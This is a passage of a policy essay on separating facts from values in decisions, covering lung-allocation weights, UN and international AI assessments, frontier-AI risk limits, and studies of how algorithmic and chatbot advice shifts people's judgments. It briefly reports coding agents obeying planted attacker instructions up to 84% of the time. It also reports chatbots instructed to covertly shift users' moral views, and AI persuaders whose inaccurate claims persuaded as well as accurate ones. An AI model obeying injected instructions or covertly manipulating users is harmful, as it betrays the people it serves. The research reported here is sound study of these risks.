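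Besides raising the weight from 10% to 15%, the board replaced the distance scale. Under the old scale, a patient 1,000 nautical miles from the donor scored about 1.3 points less than a patient 400 miles away. Under the new scale, the gap is 9 points. Before the change, a distant patient with about 275 expected days left could tie with a nearer patient who would live out the year, if they were equal in other respects. Now the distant patient must be down to about 100 days. The table of weights does not show most of this change, just as the 5% weight on blood type did not show how little type O patients got.

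In the 2021 simulations, raising the weight on distance from 10% to 15% increased waiting-list deaths from 260 to 269 and cut the median distance from 353 to 283 miles. Those simulations had the blood-type error and used a gentler distance scale, so the true figures may differ a good deal. If the change leads more organisations to follow the ranking, some patients whom they now skip will benefit. How many would benefit was the most important factual question for the decision.

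The Lung Transplant Foundation (2026) and other patient groups wrote to HRSA and the network in February asking for clarification. According to a May comment on OPTN's *Update on Lung Continuous Distribution Policy*, seventeen patient organisations objected in a later letter that the Lung Committee had unanimously opposed the change, that early modelling suggested more deaths among high-risk patients, and that the board had voted before asking for public comment. The original weights had gone through a survey, ten simulations and two months of comment, but the board changed them all with one vote. The expiry date at least forces the board to decide again after hearing from the public.

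### A limit on pooling beliefs and values separately

A committee with perfect survey data on everyone's values and beliefs could still reject an option that every member prefers. This can happen if it averages the beliefs into one set of probabilities, averages the values into one set of weights, and chooses whatever scores best. The economists Aanund Hylland and Richard Zeckhauser showed in 1979, in *The Impossibility of Bayesian Group Decision Making with Separate Aggregation of Beliefs and Values*, that any rule that pools beliefs and values separately will sometimes have this result, unless one person's views decide.

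Suppose two residents, X and Y, both back a new traffic scheme. X gains 10 if the scheme makes traffic fall and loses 12 if it makes traffic rise. Y, who perhaps owns a petrol station, gains 10 if traffic rises and loses 12 if it falls. X thinks there is an 80% chance of a fall, and Y thinks the chance is 20%.

- X expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6.
- Y expects 0.8 × 10 − 0.2 × 12 = 5.6.
- The average belief is a 50% chance of a fall.
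- The average value is (10 − 12)/2 = −1 if traffic falls, and also −1 if it rises.

The pooled calculation gives the scheme a score of −1, so the council rejects something that both residents want. A different average of the beliefs would not help, because the scheme scores −1 whichever way traffic goes. If the council gives X's values 60% of the weight, the scheme passes only when the pooled chance of a fall is above about 73%, which requires giving X's forecast 88% of the weight. To respect unanimity in this example, the rule has to favour the same person on both facts and values. Any rule that favours one person only partly will reject a unanimous preference in some other example, and only a rule that follows one person completely avoids this.

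Itzhak Gilboa, Dov Samet and David Schmeidler replied in *Utilitarian Aggregation of Beliefs and Tastes* (2004) that a group need not honour agreement of this sort. In their example, two men both want to fight a duel because each is confident of winning. They agree on the duel only because they disagree about its result, and at least one of them is badly wrong. Gilboa and his colleagues therefore require the group to respect unanimity only when its members share the relevant probabilities. They prove that, under this weaker condition, the group's beliefs and its values must each be a weighted average of its members', so the two can again be pooled separately.

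The reply seems right for the traffic scheme. Whatever happens, one resident will lose 12 and the other will gain 10, and the council can know this without a forecast. But the reply assumes that X's 10 and Y's 12 are on the same scale, which is a value choice, and someone who rejects such comparisons has little besides unanimity to go on. The reply is also weaker for private matters. Two adults who bet on a horse race disagree about the facts in the same way, and most people would let them bet. A council that overrules X and Y has to explain why a street differs from a wager, and the usual explanation is that other people live on the street.

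The lung system mostly avoids the problem by using one set of forecasts for everybody. But a patient at an isolated hospital and a patient in a big city might both want distance to count for more, each expecting it to bring in more lungs. They probably can't both be right, because the supply is limited, so the committee would have good reason to show them a simulation before treating their agreement as a mandate. In 2020 the committee asked the public for weights several months before the first simulations were ready, so respondents had to rely on their own forecasts. Committee members repeated the exercise after discussing their differences. The committee could also have invited the 196 respondents to repeat it once there were results to show them, which would have taken each of them about eight minutes.

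## International scientific assessments of AI and the question of acceptable risk

The lung committee had years of records about who died waiting and who died after surgery. Governments deciding what to do about advanced AI have far less evidence, because the systems are new and developers replace them within months. Since 2023, governments have set up two international assessments of the evidence, and both leave policy to others. Much of that policy depends on how much risk from an advanced AI model people should accept, a question neither assessment answers. For now, the companies that build the models mostly decide that themselves.

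### Two assessments

On 26 August 2025, UN member states created the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI without a vote. Under the General Assembly resolution *Terms of reference and modalities for the establishment and functioning* (2025), the panel's 40 members serve for three years as individuals, not as representatives of their governments or employers. They must disclose conflicts of interest, no more than two may share a nationality or an affiliation, and none may work for the UN. Each year they write a "policy-relevant but non-prescriptive" report, a phrase close to the IPCC's description of its own work. They present the report at a new annual meeting, the Global Dialogue on AI Governance, where governments discuss what to do. The resolution limits both the panel and the Dialogue to non-military uses of AI.

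The UN secretary-general, António Guterres, chose the 40 from more than 2,600 candidates, according to the Philippine newspaper Inquirer. An American official said the United States would not "cede authority over AI to international bodies" that authoritarian governments might influence, and complained that the selection had not been transparent.

The Independent International Scientific Panel on AI (2026) wrote its preliminary report in about six weeks and published it on 1 July. The panel's chairs are Yoshua Bengio, a Canadian computer scientist, and Maria Ressa, a Filipino journalist who won the Nobel Peace Prize. The report separates facts from values well in its treatment of jobs. Among American workers aged 22 to 25 in occupations exposed to AI, employment had fallen by roughly 15% relative to other workers, while Danish data showed almost no effect. The panel reported both findings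 and concluded that research does not yet show clearly what AI will do to employment.

The other assessment grew out of the 2023 AI Safety Summit at Bletchley Park in England, and Bengio chairs it too. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), published in February, describes the capabilities and risks of general-purpose AI, meaning systems such as chatbots that can do many kinds of task. It makes no specific policy recommendations. More than 30 countries and international organisations nominated advisers, who gave technical comments but did not control the text.

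The two bodies have a chair in common, and two computer scientists on the UN panel, Bernhard Schölkopf and Teresa Ludermir, were senior advisers to the Safety Report. The panel also cites the Safety Report for several of its own main points. When the two assessments agree, readers should not count them as two independent opinions.

### Where findings turn into judgments

The central warning on the web page introducing the Independent International Scientific Panel on AI's *Preliminary Report* is that "current safeguards cannot keep pace with the growth of AI's capabilities". Parts of this warning rest on measured facts. Top scores on Humanity's Last Exam, a test of 2,500 questions that experts wrote to be too hard for AI, rose from 8% to 45% in 16 months. When attackers planted instructions in material that a coding agent would read, the agent carried out their harmful commands as often as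 84% of the time.

Capabilities and safeguards have no common unit of measurement, so whether safeguards keep pace depends on how much protection someone thinks is enough. A filter that stops 99% of misuse may be sufficient for a model that can write fraudulent emails but far too weak for one that could help somebody start a pandemic. Saying that safeguards "cannot" keep pace is also a forecast, since better ones might arrive. The panel could instead have reported how often each kind of safeguard fails and what a failure might lead to, and left governments to judge whether the protection is adequate.

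Some lines in the report go further. The panel calls agentic AI, which acts on its own by browsing the web, running code or operating other software, "a step change that demands action". Evidence can show how far these systems differ from earlier ones, but it cannot by itself establish that anyone should act. In a passage on chatbots that flatter users and reinforce their delusions, the panel writes that "Legal incentives are needed for companies to develop safer systems". That is policy-prescriptive on any ordinary reading. It also goes beyond the panel's evidence, since the panel lists the effectiveness of governance instruments among its gaps and calls the evidence for it thin. The panel could have used the if-clause that Peters defends and written that if a government wants chatbots to be safer than the market makes them, legal liability is one way to try. It could then have said how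 well liability has worked elsewhere.

Lines like these are rare in the report, and most are too vague for a government to read as orders. Choices about scope probably have more influence, because they determine what readers never see. The General Assembly made the largest one when it excluded military AI. Bengio and colleagues narrowed the 2026 edition of their Safety Report to "emerging risks", those that arise at the frontier of AI capabilities, and left out bias, privacy, copyright and the environment, which the 2025 edition had covered. They explained that careful analysis is especially valuable where uncertainty is high, and that other assessments, including the UN panel's, would consider the broader concerns. These grounds are reasonable and stated at the front, so readers can see the value choice. Still, a minister who reads only the Safety Report will learn a good deal about how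 AI might help someone build a weapon and little about biased hiring software. The UN panel says that it concentrates on some of the "most pressing" opportunities and risks, but its summary gives no criteria for what counts as pressing.

### What the co-chairs said

At the launch, reporters asked several times why the panel had recommended nothing. Bengio answered, according to the United Nations transcript, that "there's truth and there's preferences", and that mixing the two distorts the truth. He gave the political wrangling over the IPCC's summaries as an example. He argued that recommending policies would politicise the panel's work and damage its ability to supply the evidence. Ressa added that the report is usable in Washington, Beijing and Manila because it stays out of policy. Kantrowitz had defended the science court on similar grounds. An AFP reporter objected that the IPCC had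 spent years describing the climate problem without much effect. Bengio replied that the Global Dialogue exists to find common ground on policy, and that scientists, including him and Ressa, argue for policies elsewhere.

That is a sensible division of roles, but the co-chairs did not keep to it on the day. In the press release from the United Nations (2026), Ressa said that the risks to societies, to security and to the human species "are too high". This is a judgment about acceptable risk, which the body she co-chairs had taken care not to make. In a joint message quoted in Media Rights Agenda's *UN Scientific Panel Warns AI Benefits Will Depend on Governance*, the co-chairs wrote that the race for competitive advantage was leading the world into risks "whose magnitude is grossly underestimated", and that AI was becoming "a weapon and a tool of domination". UN News (2026) reported that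 Guterres told governments "do not wait", which he is entitled to do as a politician. Most newspaper readers would not have noticed which of these statements came from the scientific assessment.

Ressa once told reporters that she was no longer speaking as a chair of the panel. If both co-chairs did this whenever they gave an opinion, they could keep advocating without lending the panel's authority to their views.

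Ressa also described the report as "the minimum we all agree on", and as the floor of the panel's concern rather than the ceiling. The report's disclaimer describes something weaker, a broad consensus in which no member is expected to endorse every point. A minimum suits readers who mainly fear false alarms, but those who mainly fear a missed danger also need to know what the more worried members believe and why, just as the coastal planners who read the IPCC's sea-level range needed to know about the ice sheets. The panel could publish the range of its members' estimates, since its mandate covers scientific disagreements as well as consensus.

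Ressa described the panel as giving "the evidence and the options", which would make it an honest broker, but its report does not quite do that yet. The panel counted more than 40 types of governance instrument, from binding laws to voluntary codes, but for the most part could not say what each would achieve. A government choosing between mandatory testing and a duty to report accidents would find both mentioned, but little to help it compare them. The panel plans a separate brief on how well such instruments work.

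Bengio's advice to decision-makers was more subtly prescriptive. He said that AI might stop improving next month or might begin to speed up its own development, and that people in governments and companies need decisions that will hold up in any plausible scenario. This is a rule for choosing under uncertainty, although it sounds like neutral prudence, and people can reasonably reject it. Someone who gives the fastest scenario a 1% chance might prefer to spend very little preparing for it.

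### Independence from governments and companies

Tony Oweke, who negotiated on AI at the UN for a bloc of 134 developing countries, writes in the Council on Foreign Relations' *The UN's AI Panel Could Shape Global Governance* that governments trust an assessment if it responds to their priorities and represents different countries, while scientists outside the panel trust it if governments could not influence its conclusions. Too much government involvement damages its credibility, but without enough of it the findings can become irrelevant to policy.

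The IPCC and its counterpart for biodiversity handle this by giving governments defined tasks, but as a result their assessments take years. The AI panel reports every year, and governments do not approve its text. Oweke recalls that developing countries wanted governments to have some role in guiding the panel and more say in nominating experts, while richer countries fiercely opposed any channel for government influence. Governments agreed more easily that the panel needed protection from technology companies, but he doubts they have secured it, since four of the 40 members hold their main jobs at large American technology firms. The resolution also left the panel's procedures vague because governments could not agree on anything more detailed.

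This design has an advantage over the IPCC's in separating facts from values, because no delegation can delete a comparison it dislikes, as delegations did in Berlin in 2014. But governments can more easily ignore a text they had no part in approving, and the United States rejected the panel's authority before the panel had published anything. The design does less well on framing, because the AI panel chooses its own topics within a very broad mandate, whereas IPCC member governments approve the outline of each report. The panel's 40 members come from 37 countries, but the people whom AI affects did not elect them.

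The two functions can be separated. Governments and other groups could put questions to the panel in public, and the panel could answer them without submitting its answers for approval. The panel says it "stands ready to take on new tasks as set by Member States", so this arrangement would not need a new resolution.

### Waiting for clear evidence

Both assessments describe what Bengio and colleagues call the "evidence dilemma". Governments that act too early may entrench rules that do not work, and governments that wait for conclusive data may leave people exposed to serious harm. Demanding clear evidence before acting is already a value choice, even if it seems to postpone one, because it implies a judgment about how bad each error is. Suppose a minister will restrict a type of model only once she is 95% sure that it is dangerous. Her decision threshold, F / (F + M), is then 0.95, which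 means that she treats a needless restriction as 19 times as bad as a missed danger. She may have reasons for this weighting, but she should be aware of it.

This calculation assumes she must decide now or never, but in practice she can also wait and learn. Suppose a needless rule causes a loss of 1, never adopting a needed rule causes a loss of 6, and there is a 20% chance that the danger is real.

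- If she adopts the rule now, the expected loss is 0.8 × 1 = 0.8.
- If she never adopts it, the expected loss is 0.2 × 6 = 1.2.
- If she waits two years for a study that will settle the question, the expected loss is 0.2 times whatever part of the 6 falls within those two years.

If half of the harm would come in the two years, waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 3 = 0.6 and is the best of the three options. If five-sixths would come by then, waiting has an expected loss of 0.2 × 5 = 1.0, and she should act at once. The choice changes when the share reaches two-thirds. How fast the harm would arrive is a factual input, while rating the full harm at 6 is a value choice.

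Two features of AI favour acting early. Bengio told reporters that studies of AI's effect on jobs take one or two years, during which the models keep improving. The study that the minister is waiting for may therefore settle the question only for models no longer in use. The panel also points out that some mistakes with AI can't be reversed. However, a rule that is hard to repeal makes the harm from acting needlessly much larger than 1. An expiry date, like the one the transplant network attached to its emergency change, limits that harm.

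Companies also have to decide how much risk is acceptable. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several developers tested new models and could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The developers added safeguards without waiting for proof of the danger and then released the models, which means they judged the remaining risk acceptable.

### Who sets the limits now

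According to *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* (2026), organisations should set their criteria for acceptable risk before they assess the risk. This makes it harder for them to adjust the limit until a product passes. American aviation regulators have had such a limit for decades: a failure that would prevent a safe flight and landing should not happen more than once in a billion flight-hours. An aircraft type that flies 10 million hours a year should therefore suffer a given failure no more than about once a century. Regulators based the figure on past accidents, which had included about one serious accident per million flight-hours. Aircraft systems had caused roughly a tenth of these, and the regulators divided that tenth among about a hundred possible failures. The accident record is a factual input, but the decision that new aircraft should be no more dangerous than earlier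 ones is a value choice.

AI developers seldom state a limit as a probability. Most instead use frameworks based on capability thresholds, which are levels of ability that trigger extra safeguards or a delay once a model reaches them in tests. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025. The version OpenAI adopted in April 2025 concerns "severe harm", which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars of economic damage. OpenAI thus decided which harms to cover, but it did not say how likely a severe harm could be before the company would refuse to release a model.

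The UN panel says that these thresholds "remain defined by the developers", without external verification. In its example from April 2026, Anthropic's model Mythos proved unusually good at finding software flaws, including one that had gone unnoticed for 27 years in OpenBSD, an operating system known for its security. Because attackers could use this ability as well as defenders, Anthropic gave access only to a selected group of organisations. That may well have been the right decision, but a company made it on behalf of everyone who depends on the software.

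*Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (2025) gave one developer 4% for how well it set a risk tolerance. The developer had promised to bring risks to an "appropriate" or "acceptable" level without defining either word. The evaluators granted that the science is immature but said the company should still state the tolerance it currently uses, since it "nonetheless will operate with one". They are right, because a company that releases a model has accepted whatever risk comes with it, and refusing to name a figure only keeps others from examining that choice.

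Many developers also rely on marginal risk, the difference between the risk with their model and the risk at a chosen baseline. *Open Problems in Frontier AI Risk Management* notes that they choose different baselines. This framing choice can matter more than the limit on added risk. Suppose an amateur hacker's attempts to break into a certain kind of company succeed 2% of the time with a search engine, 5% with the AI models already on sale, and 6% with a new model. The new model adds four percentage points compared with the search engine but only one compared with its rivals. If every developer uses rival models as the baseline and accepts one extra point, ten successive releases could raise the success rate from 5% to 15% without any developer breaking its own rule.

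The European Union makes developers set their own limits on acceptable risk. Its AI Act requires companies with the most capable general-purpose models to assess and reduce "systemic" risks, and a code of practice from July 2025 gives them a way to comply. Companies that sign the code agree to define and justify their criteria for acceptable risk, and to go ahead with a model only if it meets them. European officials can question the criteria, but the code sets no maximum probability of harm.

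California's 2025 law on frontier AI makes a similar division. It defines a catastrophic risk as a material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. Large developers must publish the thresholds they use to identify such risks. The legislature decided which harms count and left developers to work out how probable a harm must be for the risk to be "material".

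Governments sometimes intervene in single cases too. At the UN launch, an Al Jazeera reporter said that the United States government had withdrawn access to the models Mythos and Fable 5 and had restored it the night before. Unless a government publishes its criteria, developers and the public cannot tell what limit it applied or whether the next model would pass.

### Estimates on both sides of a limit

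Even a numerical public limit would leave a large choice open. Suppose a regulator decides that no model may have more than a 0.1% chance per year of causing a catastrophe, and experts' estimates for a new model range from 0.01% to 1%.

| What the regulator compares with the 0.1% limit | Figure | Result |
|---|---|---|
| The lowest estimate | 0.01% | The model passes easily |
| The geometric mean of the two ends (the square root of their product) | 0.1% | The model is exactly at the limit |
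| The ordinary average of the two ends | 0.505% | The model fails |
| The highest estimate | 1% | The model fails by a factor of ten |

Probability theory can settle part of this. If the regulator thinks the low and high estimates are equally likely to be right, the overall chance of a catastrophe is their average, about 0.5%, and nearly all of it comes from the high estimate. For the overall chance to fall below 0.1%, she would have to be about 91% sure that the low estimate is correct. So a developer cannot fairly rely on the low estimate just because experts disagree. It has to explain why the high estimate has less than about a 9% chance of being correct.

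Other parts of the decision are value choices. A limit of 0.1% already implies that a catastrophe is 999 times as bad as needlessly holding back a model. Comparing the limit with the highest estimate instead of the average has about the same effect as halving the limit, so a catastrophe then counts as roughly 2,000 times as bad. The regulator may want that extra margin, especially if she suspects that the experts have overlooked something. But she would be adding caution to an already cautious limit, as risk managers did when they added safety margins to assessments that already contained several. She should announce the limit and which estimate it applies to before anyone has seen the figures. Otherwise, whoever makes the final decision can pick the end of the range that gives the answer they want and present it as the experts' finding.

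Burden of proof works in much the same way. If a model may go on sale unless someone shows that its risk exceeds 0.1%, this model could be sold, because the experts cannot show that. If the developer must instead show that the risk is below 0.1%, the model could not be sold on the same evidence.

It is also unclear whether the limit applies to each model or to all of them together. If ten developers each offer three models, and each model has an independent 0.1% chance of causing a catastrophe each year, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 3% a year and 26% over ten years. People who would accept a 0.1% yearly risk from one model might be appalled by the combined risk over a decade.

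### Public limits or developers' limits

One of the better reasons for a public limit is that no single developer controls the total risk. Another is that most of the people who would suffer in a catastrophe are neither customers nor shareholders of the company that caused it, so they get less of the benefit and have no say. A third is competition between developers. In its 2025 framework, OpenAI reserved the right to adjust its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. This is understandable, since holding back alone may achieve little, but it lets the least cautious developer influence everyone's limit. A common limit would remove that pressure.

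Public bodies have set such limits for other dangerous industries. Britain's Health and Safety Executive has long treated the risk of an industrial accident that kills 50 or more people as intolerable if it is expected more than once in 5,000 years (0.02% a year). Below that limit, companies must still reduce the risk until further measures would cost far more than they are worth. Parliament did not vote on the limit, but officials published it with their reasoning, and they answer to ministers who can change it.

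The main argument for leaving limits to developers is that the risk estimates are poor. The aviation figure came from a long record of accidents, but no such record exists for AI catastrophes, and the UN panel says that the extent of the biological risk remains poorly understood. If the law set a limit that nobody could reliably measure against, companies would hire experts who produce low estimates, critics would hire experts who produce high ones, and the dispute about values would continue as if it were a scientific one. The panel also reports that most governments in advanced economies lack the technical staff to keep up with the technology. Developers know their systems better and can revise a framework in weeks, while a bad number in a statute might last for years. A flat limit also leaves out benefits. Keeping Mythos from attackers kept it from defenders outside the selected group,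 who might have used it to find flaws in their own software.

These are good objections to a numerical limit that each model must meet by law, but they do not show that companies should decide how much risk the public bears. Poor estimates are a problem with the factual inputs, and a developer that sets its own limit has the same poor estimates. In 1986, American nuclear regulators also had very uncertain estimates of the chance of a reactor accident, but they still published a goal that such accidents should add no more than 0.1% to the risk of accidental death that people near a plant already faced from other causes. They used the goal to guide the rules they wrote and did not make each reactor prove that it met the goal.

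Legislatures could similarly decide now which AI harms count, roughly how much yearly risk to tolerate from the whole industry, and who has to prove what when the evidence is unclear. Developers would keep the work they do best, estimating the risks, and independent evaluators would supply estimates too. Until the estimates are good enough to use directly, regulators could write rules about capabilities and safeguards that aim for that risk level, and explain how each rule helps meet it.

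It would be harder to decide whose legislature should endorse a limit. Californians could endorse one through their representatives, but a model that exceeded it could harm people in Nairobi who had no vote on it. The UN panel notes that 118 countries, mostly in the global South, take no part in the major discussions of AI governance. Those countries have seats at the Global Dialogue, which can debate a limit but cannot impose one. Before it next meets, in New York in May 2027, member states could ask the panel to estimate how much harm several possible limits would prevent and what they would cost, so that they would at least be debating the same figures.

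## How AI advice affects the values of the people it informs

Advisers can supply facts and leave value judgments to others only if the facts don't change how people weigh the outcomes. A council told there is a 30% chance of flooding is supposed to update its estimate of the risk but keep its view of how bad a flood would be compared with an evacuation. In *Algorithmic Risk Assessments Can Alter Human Decision-Making Processes in High-Stakes Government Contexts*, Green and Chen (2021) tested whether people do this when the forecast comes from an algorithm, and concluded that they may not.

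### Green and Chen's experiment

Green and Chen analysed answers from 2,140 Americans they recruited through Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. About half decided whether to jail criminal defendants until their trials. The others decided whether the government should lend people money to improve their homes. Jailing a defendant may prevent a new crime or a missed court date, but it takes away the liberty of someone who has not been convicted. Refusing a loan avoids a possible default, but it denies help to the low-income applicants the loans are meant to support.

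An algorithm's risk estimate is meant to change what people believe about a risk, but it can also change how much weight they give that risk in their decisions. Asking every participant for both an estimate and a decision would have separated these effects, but being asked for an estimate might have made people think more about risk, so different people did the two tasks. Half the participants saw the algorithm's estimate beside each defendant's or applicant's details, without any recommendation, and the other half saw no estimate. Within each half, a quarter estimated risks and the rest made decisions. The average estimate for each defendant or applicant then served as a proxy for what the decision-makers in the same half believed.

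The algorithm made people's estimates more accurate in both settings. For the loans, it also lowered the average perceived risk of default from 38.5% to 24.3%. In simulations where people weighed risk as before, this reduced rejections from 22.2% to 14.9%, but actual rejections rose to 23.2%. When people perceived an applicant's risk as 30%, those who had not seen the algorithm's estimate had an 8.7% chance of rejecting the applicant, compared with 18.8% for those who had.

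The fitted curves imply that a typical participant was as likely to reject as to approve an applicant at a perceived risk of 69% without the algorithm and 52% with it. This means that participants treated a default as a little less than half as bad as turning away a good borrower without the algorithm, and about nine-tenths as bad with it. These figures are extrapolations, because few applicants seemed that risky. Alternatively, people may turn down roughly the worst fifth of applicants whatever numbers they see. In that case the algorithm did not change their values, but applicants still lost the loans that better estimates should have brought them.

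When judging defendants, participants reacted more sharply to differences in risk if they had the algorithm's advice. The algorithm cut the chance of jail by 6.3 percentage points for a defendant with a perceived risk of 30% and raised it by 8.7 points for one at 60%. The risk threshold for jail hardly moved, from 46% to 45%, so participants seem to have applied the same weights more consistently rather than adopted new ones. Green and Chen interpret the result as a change in how people factor risk into decisions, and say their data rule out the possibility that participants were only more certain of their estimates. On either reading, the change affected who went to jail. In the simulations, it reduced detention by 4.9 points for white defendants but only 3.0 points for Black defendants, whose estimated risks were higher on average, and so widened the gap between them from 5.6 to 7.5 points.

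Participants did not seem to notice that risk influenced them more after they saw the algorithm's estimates. They expressed less support for basing decisions on risk than participants who had not seen the estimates. An agency therefore could not find such an effect by asking its staff.

### Judges and child-protection workers

The participants were lay people who made 30 quick decisions from files, and their decisions did not affect whether anyone went to jail. Studies of professionals have since had more mixed results. Most of these studies record what officials decided but not what they believed, so it is unclear whether the advice changed officials' beliefs or how they weigh competing considerations.

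A study of bail in Kentucky comes closest to separating the effect of a recommendation from the effect of new information. Judges already had an algorithm's prediction of whether each defendant would be rearrested or miss court. In June 2011 the state kept the predictions the same but added a recommendation not to demand money for release if the predicted risk was low or moderate. Albright (2025), in *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, found that lenient decisions in those cases then rose by about 50%. Part of the rise may reflect new information, because some judges had probably been ignoring the predictions before. She estimates that the recommendation alone raised lenient decisions by 30% to 40% in cases just below the cut-off for high risk.

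Her explanation is that a judge who follows a recommendation shares the blame if the defendant commits a crime. This does not suggest that Kentucky's judges came to care more about liberty. The recommendation reduced the personal consequences of releasing someone who then commits a crime, which shifts a judge's decision threshold just as a change in values would. McLaughlin and Spiess (2022), in *Algorithmic Assistance with Recommendation-Dependent Preferences*, had modelled this possibility, treating the recommendation as a default with a penalty for departing from it. Whoever drew the line between moderate and high risk made a value choice, and the judges' decisions moved towards it.

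Dozens of American jurisdictions now use a pretrial tool, the Public Safety Assessment, that deliberately separates factual predictions from value choices. Its scores are calculated the same way everywhere, but each jurisdiction turns them into a recommendation using its own framework, which reflects local values. *Triage Score* (Imai, Shin and colleagues, 2026) reports a trial in Utah that randomly decided whether the judge saw the result. When the system favoured release without cash bail, judges agreed in about 28% of cases if they could see the result and about 20% if they could not. The judges saw the scores and recommendation together, so the trial cannot show which made the difference. Kentucky's experience suggests that the recommendation matters a good deal.

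Algorithmic advice has influenced judges less elsewhere. *Does Algorithmic Uncertainty Sway Human Experts?* (2026) summarises a Wisconsin trial in which the same tool had little overall effect on judges' decisions. In Virginia, where judges received risk scores for sentencing, higher scores led to longer sentences, but judges stayed lenient to young defendants whatever their scores, and used the scores less over time. Young offenders are often high risk, but many people also think they deserve more mercy, and the judges seem to have kept showing it even when the scores were high.

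Child-protection workers have to weigh the danger to a child against the harm of investigating a family needlessly. Grimon and Mills (2025), in *Better Together?*, ran a randomised trial with a sample of 4,681 that let some teams consult a score predicting whether the child would end up in foster care. Children in the group with the score had 21% fewer hospital admissions for injuries. Teams with the score did not investigate more families overall, or more high-scoring ones, and they investigated low-scoring Black children less often. The researchers think the score freed workers to ask where a visit would help, which is a better question than who is at most risk. Baron, Ghosh and Lombardo (2026), in *Predictive Risk Scores in the Public Sector*, studied 4,752 referrals in Northampton County. Supervisors who saw a score placed more of the highest-risk children in foster care and changed little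 for the rest, and they found no evidence of wider racial disparities.

Field evidence therefore gives limited support to the fear that a risk score will make every official more risk-averse. Professionals have other aims and more information than the algorithm, and they often discount its scores. But that protection depends on experience, which most people who ask a chatbot for advice lack.

### Chatbots and moral judgments

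Moral dilemmas test more directly whether advice changes people's values, because the facts are stated in the dilemma. In the best-known example, the trolley problem, a runaway trolley will kill five people unless somebody diverts it onto a track where it will kill one. A reader who changes her mind about diverting the trolley after talking to a chatbot has not learned anything new about who will die.

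In *ChatGPT's advice drives moral judgments with or without justification* (2025), participants read advice on whether to sacrifice one person to save five. The advice moved their judgments even when it came without an argument. In *Large Language Model Counterarguments in Older Adults* (2026), 32% of participants reversed their judgment about diverting a trolley after reading a chatbot's counterargument, and 37% did so about pushing a man off a footbridge to stop it. The study had no group that heard the same arguments from a person, so it doesn't establish that arguments are more persuasive when they come from AI.

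According to *Morally Programmed LLMs Reshape Human Morality* (2026), people who talked to a chatbot programmed to follow deontology, the view that some acts are wrong whatever good they do, became more deontological than a control group. A chatbot programmed to follow utilitarianism, which judges acts by their total consequences, made people more utilitarian. The effects were moderate to large, around 0.7 standard deviations.

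*Brief chatbot interactions produce lasting changes in human moral values* (2026) reports the most worrying result, from 53 people who each discussed four moral scenarios with a chatbot instructed to shift their views and four with a chatbot given no such instructions. The instructed chatbot moved their judgments in the intended direction, whether stricter or more lenient, and the shift was larger two weeks later. Participants found both chatbots equally likable and convincing and did not realise that one had been instructed to persuade them. With so few participants, the size of the effect is very uncertain, and it is odd for an effect to grow after the conversation ends. The result needs a larger replication before anyone relies on it.

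### The persuasion contests

*AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue* (Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues, 2026) is a much larger study of policy opinions. It reports four experiments with 6,923 people, most of whom rated their agreement with a British policy proposal before and after discussing it by text with an AI model or a person. The conversations typically lasted 14 minutes. The human persuaders included finalists and champions of international debating competitions, who chose the issues, had about eight hours of paid preparation and could win £1,000.

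| Persuader | Rise in agreement compared with a chat about something else (percentage points) |
|---|---|
| Random online workers | 4.7 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 |
| Top tenth of an online persuasion tournament | 7.2 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 |
| Elite debaters after practising against the AI | 9.7 |
| AI models | about 13 |

None of the 275 human persuaders in the first two experiments did reliably better than the AI. In another experiment, people could donate some of a £1 bonus to Save the Children. Talking to the AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, compared with 6.6 pence for talking to canvassers from a firm that had raised money for the charity for years.

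Among 2,782 people surveyed again five to ten months later, the AI's effect on opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect had vanished. A single conversation therefore has little lasting effect, though people who ask a chatbot about politics every week would keep renewing the AI's influence.

### Facts, selection or values?

These chatbots had instructions to persuade by giving information, and several results suggest that information accounted for most of their persuasive effect. The AI made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, compared with roughly three for the debaters before coaching. When the researchers limited the AI to the debaters' message length and speed, its claims fell to about 12 and its advantage over the coached debaters disappeared. These limits lowered people's ratings of how much they had learned by about twice as much as their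 ratings of how well the AI understood them. Human persuaders who said they had relied mainly on stories, shared values or open questions were no more persuasive than those who relied on facts.

Accurate and inaccurate claims had about the same association with persuasion, and people felt they had learned as much from the inaccurate ones. The share of a persuader's claims that were inaccurate was almost unrelated to whether listeners thought the persuader had lied.

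Perfect accuracy would not have made the conversations fair, because each persuader argued for an assigned side and selected claims to support it. A chatbot that gave a villager 37 accurate reasons to oppose a bypass, and none to want one, could leave her with a badly wrong idea of what the bypass would do. Hackenburg and colleagues counted the claims and checked them, but that cannot show what the persuaders left out. Such omissions are framing, as they were when advisers' shortlists left out options during the pandemic, but these happen in private conversations that nobody else reads.

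It is still unclear whether the AI also changed how much weight people give to different values. Someone may agree more with a policy because she now expects it to work better or because she now cares more about the people it helps. The most likely explanation is that many one-sided claims changed what people believed. Green and Chen's method could test this. After the conversation, one group would estimate the policy's effects and another would rate the policy. Researchers could then check whether the ratings had shifted more than the change in beliefs explains.

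For public decisions, it may not matter much whether the advice changed people's values or their beliefs about the facts. A voter who keeps her values but gets her probability estimates from one side will reach the decision that side wants. The moral dilemma results suggest that advice can change values too, so an adviser that wants to leave the choice to her has to be careful with both.

### Rules that ask chatbots to stay neutral

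OpenAI's Model Spec, a public document on how its models should behave, tells the assistant not to steer users in pursuit of an agenda. Under this rule, steering includes selective emphasis, leaving out viewpoints and refusing to discuss controversial topics. On disputed questions, the assistant should describe the significant views fairly, give the best arguments for each and explain how much support each has. OpenAI makes an exception for fundamental human rights violations such as genocide and slavery, which the assistant should clearly call wrong.

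Anthropic's constitution for its model Claude, rewritten in January 2026, compares Claude to a judge, a mediator or a civil servant, who serves people on all sides of deep disagreements. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested questions, avoid loaded words and not volunteer opinions on hot-button issues. This applies mainly where informed people disagree because their values differ or the evidence is ambiguous. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so even if some people won't like it. Anthropic also notes that Claude talks to so many people that nudging them towards its own views could affect society far more than one person doing the same.

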